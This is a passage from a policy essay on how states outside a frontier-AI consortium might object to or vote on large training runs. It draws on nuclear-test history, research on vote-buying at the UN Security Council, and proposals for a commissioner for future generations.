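The acting states gave way most readily when they had little to lose. No company had found a deposit in Antarctica worth mining. France could test underground, and the United States could test at Christmas Island. When no good alternative existed, as in the Marshall Islands in 1954 and the Sahara in 1960, the tests went on.

The inequality used earlier shows that outsiders can stop a larger training run more easily when the members have a good alternative. In that example, the members had a net gain of 5 from the larger run, so outsiders had to impose a loss of 5 on them to stop it. If the members could instead get a net gain of 4 by training a smaller system or by completing more safety work first, they would lose only 1 by giving up the larger run, and a much weaker objection would be enough. Outsiders only have to find the alternative and ask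 for it, even if they don't care about the members' gain.

This explanation fits most of the cases, but it is easy to abuse, because one can always conclude afterwards that a state cared little about whatever it gave up. The evidence from before the decision that the state cared little is fairly good for French testing, Antarctic mining and the American change of site. It is weaker for driftnets, since the fleets were profitable and their governments defended them, and sanctions probably made the difference in that case.

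More than one explanation can also apply to the same case. Australia and France had the power to block the mining convention, and they were willing to use it because mining offered them so little. If geologists had found a rich oilfield in Australia's sector, its government might have signed.

### How much four cases can prove

Only the Antarctic Treaty states acted together as a club. The nuclear powers mostly acted alone, and the fishing states had no joint organisation for using driftnets. There is therefore less evidence on how clubs treat outsiders than on how determined governments do. A club could be more responsive than a single government because its members have different interests, or less responsive because each member can blame the others.

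All four cases are also well known, partly because they produced court cases, UN debates and large archives. Cases where a government quietly accepted an objection, or where outsiders never objected because they expected to lose, would be harder to find. Lithuania's failed objections to the Belarusian nuclear power station fit the pattern, but they add only one case.

Outsiders acting alone did not stop the whole activity in any of these four cases. Even if these cases were a fair sample, they would leave a lot of uncertainty, because if outsiders normally succeeded half the time, four failures in a row would still happen in about one in sixteen samples. The cases are strong evidence that governments don't routinely abandon valuable activities when outsiders object, but they cannot show that outsiders always fail.

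The objectors may not have caused some of the successes either. The United States might have improved its precautions after Bravo without any petition, and France might have moved its tests underground in the same year without a lawsuit. Rusk's letter is better evidence of their influence than most, because he listed UN supervision, the International Court and the islanders' opinions among his reasons, in private and before the decision.

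### How AI training differs

Objectors to nuclear tests could gather their own evidence. Ghana and Nigeria developed systems to measure French fallout in their countries, and Tunisia got similar help from abroad, according to The Conversation. A training run, by contrast, releases nothing that a neighbour could measure. Satellites might reveal a large data centre, but not what it was training or how the system had behaved in tests. A worried government might have to rely on assurances from a friendly consortium member, as Nigeria relied on Britain.

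None of these objections changed a state's conduct within three months, the length of a fairly short training run. The International Court took 44 days to issue its interim order against France, about half the length of such a run, and France ignored it. Outsiders would do better to object to the consortium's scaling policy or danger threshold than to a single run, because those rules affect many runs and take longer to write. They could also prepare a legal challenge in advance, since the prospect of a court case helped to change the American test site.

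Frontier AI is likely to matter to its developers at least as much as the hydrogen bomb did in 1954. The consortium's members might believe that their security and much of their future wealth depend on it. They could describe the next training run as absolutely necessary, and most outsiders would struggle to impose consequences that mattered by comparison.

However, the consortium's members may have better alternatives than the nuclear powers had. A project well ahead of its rivals could delay a run, train a smaller system, or test its latest model for longer, and still keep its lead. Asking for one of these seems more promising than asking the consortium to stop, but outsiders would still need to check that the alternative lowers their risk. Moving the bomb tests to Christmas Island spared the Marshall Islanders further tests on their atolls, but moving a training run to another country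 would protect nobody if the finished system could cause harm anywhere.

The Marshall Islanders could also point to an accident that had already happened. Their petition described burns, nausea and hair loss on two atolls, and American officials worked to prevent another accident. Outsiders who object to a training run may have only forecasts and test results, which are easier to dismiss. The first accident serious enough to convince the members could be the catastrophe the outsiders feared.

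## Would outsiders use their voice for caution?

The Marshall Islanders and the African governments that protested against nuclear tests had no vote that could stop the tests. If a consortium's charter gave non-member states a vote that could stop a training run, their governments might still let the run proceed. They might want the benefits of a more capable system or doubt that it was dangerous. They might also depend on a member for their security, or accept payment for their votes.

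### What would make outsiders agree

In the running example, outsiders as a whole stand to gain 2 from the larger training run against an expected loss of 15, so they should object. Sharing the benefits would not be enough to win them over, because even if members gave away their entire gain of 10, outsiders would gain only 12, which is less than their expected loss.

Outsiders' beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If they put the probability of catastrophe at 3 per cent instead of 5, they would expect to lose 9 and would accept the 12. The table shows their expected net gain for other combinations.

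| Probability that outsiders believe | No share of members' gain | Half of members' gain | All of members' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −13 | −8 | −3 |
| 3% | −7 | −2 | 3 |
| 2% | −4 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

Members would give up much less by changing outsiders' beliefs than by sharing the benefits. Giving away half their gain would mean giving up 5, which is all they expect to gain from the run after allowing for their own risk. They would give up almost nothing by issuing a reassuring safety report, which most governments could not check. Outsiders therefore need independent evidence even if they have a vote, because otherwise they may vote based on the members' own estimate of the risk.

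Shares in the project could also make outsiders less cautious. The 10 per cent of equity that Forethought reserves for states in good standing is too small to compensate outsiders as a whole. But a finance ministry that relied on the dividends might resist a long pause, because it would lose income in the next budget to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen.

Outsiders can be right to vote for a run. People in poor countries may have more to gain from new medicines or better crops than people who already have good hospitals and plenty of food. If outsiders' own benefit were 20 instead of 2, it would exceed their expected loss of 15. The world would gain 30 against an expected loss of 20, so it would be right to approve the run. A vote is misleading when it does not reflect what a country's people stand to gain and lose, and one vote per state makes this more likely.

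### The price of a majority

Suppose that states with half of the outsiders' votes bear a tenth of the outsiders' losses and receive a tenth of their benefits. Together these states expect to lose 1.5 and gain 0.2, a net loss of 1.3. Members expect a net gain of 5 from continuing to scale, so they could pay these states 1.3 to cover that loss and keep 3.7. The other outsiders would still have a net loss of 11.7.

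Actual populations are even more unequal. The 97 least populous UN members, just over half of the total, together have fewer than 300 million people, less than 4 per cent of the world's population.

The next table shows the estimated cost to members of compensating enough outsiders under different voting rules. The estimates assume that the nine founders in Forethought's draft are the only members, that the other 184 UN member states all vote, and that gains and losses are proportional to population.

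| Voting rule | Cheapest group that members must win over | Group's share of outsiders' population | Cost of compensating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of states | The 93 smallest states | Under 4% | About 0.5 |
| A fifth of states can block | The 148 smallest states | Under 20% | Less than 2.6 |
| Majority by population | States with half the people | 50% | 6.5 |
| More than a third of the population can block | States with two-thirds of the people | 67% | 8.7 |

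Members can afford the first two, because both cost less than their net gain of 5. Under population weighting, they would have to pay more than the run is worth to them. So even a rule that lets a fifth of governments block a run protects outsiders poorly if most governments represent few people.

Weighting votes by population would give India and China most of the votes needed for a majority. China might block an American-led run to gain time for its own developers, or approve one in return for advanced chips. Requiring a majority of both states and population would stop the two countries from approving a run by themselves. It would also keep the cost of compensation at 6.5 or more.

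The price could fall if governments thought their own votes were unlikely to decide the outcome. In the first example, 92 states were short by a total of 1.3, or about 0.014 each. If each government thinks its vote has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome, selling it adds only about 0.0014 to that government's expected loss, and members could buy all 92 votes for about 0.13. Small states could resist this by agreeing to vote as a bloc, although each would be tempted to break the agreement.

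These figures also depend on governments demanding full compensation for their people. A government that cares more about its own budget, or about staying in power, might accept far less.

### Aid for votes at the Security Council

Research on the UN Security Council gives some idea of what governments accept in exchange for their votes. Ten of the Council's fifteen seats rotate among states that serve two-year terms and cannot immediately serve again. A small country's vote is valuable only during its term, so researchers can check whether the aid it receives changes when the term begins and ends.

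*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the US aid each developing country received during its terms on the Council with the aid it received in other years. It covers 1946 to 2001 and allows for worldwide changes and regional trends. Aid was 59 per cent higher during a term, or about $16 million more for a typical country. This average is only borderline evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

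The timing is more convincing. Aid was normal in the year before a country's election to the Council, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then mostly fell back. The increase also depended on how much the Council mattered at the time. Aid rose by nearly 170 per cent, or about $45 million, in the years when the *New York Times* mentioned the Council most often, and did not rise in the years with the fewest mentions. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they could hardly have arranged to serve during a crisis.

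This pattern counts against two innocent explanations. If a seat merely drew attention to a country's poverty, aid should have stayed higher after the term ended. If a country had won both the seat and the aid because its influence was growing, aid should not have depended so much on the news.

The 170 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because the method measures proportional changes, so a move from no aid to a little counts as an enormous increase. In one check in Kuziemko and Werker's appendix, which leaves out years without US aid, the rise in important years is about 40 per cent.

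Powerful states can also pay through international organisations. The United States and its main allies hold a large share of the votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary members of the UN Security Council took part in IMF programmes 34 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for other countries. The gap shrank to about 4 percentage points after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Council members' loans came with fewer conditions but were no larger.

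Governments that refused to cooperate could lose money. After Yemen failed to support the use of force against Iraq in 1990, the United States cut off its $70 million in aid to the country. Zimbabwe reportedly faced new IMF conditions after it declined to support one resolution on Iraq, and it then supported eleven others.

*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) systematically tested whether rewards depended on how a country voted, using records of 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Neither of the other two studies did this.

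| Type of finance | Temporary members that voted with the US all year | Temporary members that voted against it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| US aid | 42% more | No clear change |
| IMF loans | 51% more | No clear change |
| World Bank loans | 51% more | No clear change |

The difference between the two groups could be due to chance for World Bank loans, but probably isn't for the other two. Dreher and colleagues also found that the United States tended to reward its friends with its own aid and less friendly governments through the IMF and World Bank. They suggest that American voters might object to helping an unfriendly government but would find it harder to trace help sent through an international organisation.

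A consortium could do the same. Its members might approve a development bank's loan, or encourage a friendly company to build a data centre, shortly before a vote on a training run. A charter that banned only payments from the project itself would not prevent either.

### How far the evidence goes

Later work has mostly supported the link between Council seats and aid. *Foreign aid funnel?* tested an earlier set of results by reshuffling the dates on which countries served, to see whether the method would find similar links for invented terms. The original findings largely held up. Bashir and Lim (2013) challenged a different claim, that the extra aid explained why some temporary members later did badly. They found that countries did poorly even when their aid had not risen.

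It is harder to show that the money changed any votes. Kuziemko and Werker point out that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. Sponsors of a resolution usually know each member's preferences before they call a vote. Some governments may have received a reward for doing what they already wanted. The study of Council votes also could not rule out other hidden causes.

A General Assembly vote looks more like a vote of all outsiders, but the evidence from it is more disputed. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* covered 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that US aid did buy votes, particularly when it came as untied grants or general support for a government's budget. It found no comparable pattern for other large Western donors. But countries that vote with the United States might already share its views. Carter and Stone (2014) set out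 to test this possibility in *Democracy and Multilateralism*. Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2019) argue in an unfinished draft, *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, that some earlier findings probably result from a flawed statistical model.

The Council studies are still a serious warning for a consortium. By one measure that Kuziemko and Werker cite, each temporary member has less than 0.2 per cent of the Council's voting power, and the five permanent members have nearly all the rest. The United States may pay for votes it does not strictly need because a unanimous Council makes its actions look more legitimate. A consortium might likewise pay for outsiders' approval even if it could go ahead without it.

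The sums are also small. Paying 93 governments $45 million each would cost about $4.2 billion in 1996 prices. Doubled for inflation, that is still only about a quarter of the cost of the European AI institution that the Centre for Future Generations proposes. Governments would probably charge more to accept a risk of catastrophe than to support a resolution on Iraq, but members could afford several times as much for a run they considered vital.

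A secret ballot would make bribery harder. In the study of Council votes, only governments that voted with the United States received clearly more money, and a buyer who couldn't see the votes couldn't target rewards as precisely. But a secret ballot would also hide each government's vote from its own citizens. Members could still promise money to every outsider if the run went ahead, which would work even if all votes stayed secret.

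### What governments have asked for

So far, governments outside the AI frontier have asked mainly for access and development. Natorski studied international texts agreed up to mid-2025 and found that they commonly present AI as the start of a new era, treat its spread as inevitable, and mention risks alongside opportunities. A 2024 General Assembly resolution, for example, promises faster progress on development and warns about the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI. If AI is inevitable, refusing a training run hardly seems an option, and it makes sense to ask for a share of the benefits instead.

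African governments made this kind of request at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. In their declaration, they noted the exponential pace of AI development and proposed a $60 billion fund to help Africa take part in it. The international AI summits have moved in the same direction. Britain called the first one, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, while India called the one it hosted in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit.

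In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen international AI bodies and agreements. They scored how much each emphasised closing the gap between rich and poor countries. They also built an index that adds the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts the emphasis on rights and safety.

| Body or agreement | Emphasis on development (0 to 2) | Index |
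|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as China proposed it | 2 | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | 2 | +2.0 |
| African Union AI strategy | 2 | +1.5 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 2 | 0.0 |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance | 1 | 0.0 |
| 2023 AI Safety Summit | 0 | −1.0 |
| EU AI Act | 0 | −2.0 |

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China, and ASEAN is a group of South-East Asian states. The scores suggest that a vote among outsiders would often depend on access to technology. But the index counts rights and safety together, so it cannot separate worries about catastrophe from those about privacy or discrimination. A government can also want both faster development at home and stricter limits on a foreign laboratory.

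China's premier, Li Qiang, announced the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. Any sovereign state could join without accepting a set of political values, and the organisation would try to widen access to AI and build skills in countries that lack them. China's accompanying action plan lists safety and controllability as principles, but places more weight on sovereignty, development and openness. When Guey and colleagues wrote in June 2026, the organisation was still a proposal with a name, a host city and a purpose, and its founders had not settled who would pay for it or how it would make decisions.

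The organisation could change how outsiders vote even if it never discusses training runs. A government that could get models and computing power from China would lose less by opposing an American-led consortium, so it might feel free to vote for caution. It might also vote against American training runs to please China while ignoring Chinese ones, which would be rivalry rather than caution. If China belonged to the consortium, relying on it for models and computing power would push governments towards approving training runs.

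Governments have shown more interest in limits when the danger was specific. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for a resolution on weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control, and only three voted against. More than 120 states have supported negotiating a treaty on such weapons. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria also signed the 2023 AI Safety Summit declaration, which warned that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". None of these steps would limit the size of a training run, but they suggest that outsiders care about danger.

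The clearest demand for limits came from private individuals. During the General Assembly's annual meeting in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signers wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human oversight. The call is poor evidence of how a serving government would vote, because a former president can sign it without risking the country's aid or its access to chips.

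However, official requests may understate governments' caution. A state that cannot stop a training run gains little by demanding a halt, but it might get a skills-training programme or cheaper computing if it asks. Agreed texts also tend to leave out demands that any influential participant opposes. Governments might ask for different things if they had a vote and enough evidence to use it.

### Public opinion

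People in non-member states may disagree with their governments, but they are not necessarily more cautious. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16 per cent were more excited, and 42 per cent felt both equally. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Australia and Brazil, compared with only 16 per cent in South Korea. The countries that would probably lead a consortium are therefore not consistently more or less concerned than the rest.

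A survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in the same year found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. Across all the countries, 70 per cent of respondents thought AI needed regulation. Someone who worries about scams or losing a job might still welcome a system that promised better medicine, so neither survey is enough to predict how people would vote on a training run with a stated chance of catastrophe. A consortium could ask citizens directly, for instance by showing randomly chosen groups in several countries the risk assessment their governments had received. If a group's answer differed greatly from its government's vote, the consortium would at least have a reason to ask why.

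### People without a vote

Some people would have no representative even if every UN member voted. They include the people of Taiwan, stateless people, and refugees, who may have fled the government that votes for them. Millions of others cannot remove their governments, which may not share their interests. Children depend on adults to consider risks that may arrive decades later.

Future generations are the largest group. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that they would gain 8 from a training run but lose 800 in a catastrophe. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe is 2 per cent and that members have given outsiders 70 per cent of their gain.

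| Group | Gain | Expected loss | How it would vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 3 | 2 | For |
| Outsiders alive today | 9 | 6 | For |
| Future generations | 8 | 16 | Against, if they could |
| Everyone | 20 | 24 | |

Every living person could approve this run after an honest vote and fair sharing, and it would still do more harm than good. How much weight to give the 800 is a hard philosophical question, because a catastrophe might prevent many of them from ever existing, and some philosophers think that a person who never exists cannot lose anything. But survivors' descendants would still inherit the damage.

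A few governments have appointed someone to speak for future people. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review a public body's decisions and recommend changes. The body must publish its response and follow the advice unless it has a good reason not to. From 2001 to 2006, Israel's parliament had a commissioner who could demand information about a bill and time to prepare an opinion, which could delay the vote. Parliament did not appoint a successor. In 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations that noted a proposal for a special envoy but did not give anyone a vote on behalf of future people.

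A consortium could appoint a commissioner for future people who combines the powers of the Welsh and Israeli offices. The commissioner would see the full risk assessment, could delay a run above the danger threshold once, and would publish an opinion that members had to answer. Members should not be able to choose the commissioner or leave the post empty, since the Israeli office disappeared when parliament stopped filling it. The commissioner should also have to explain what future people would lose if the run did not take place, because they cannot correct a representative who misjudges their interests.
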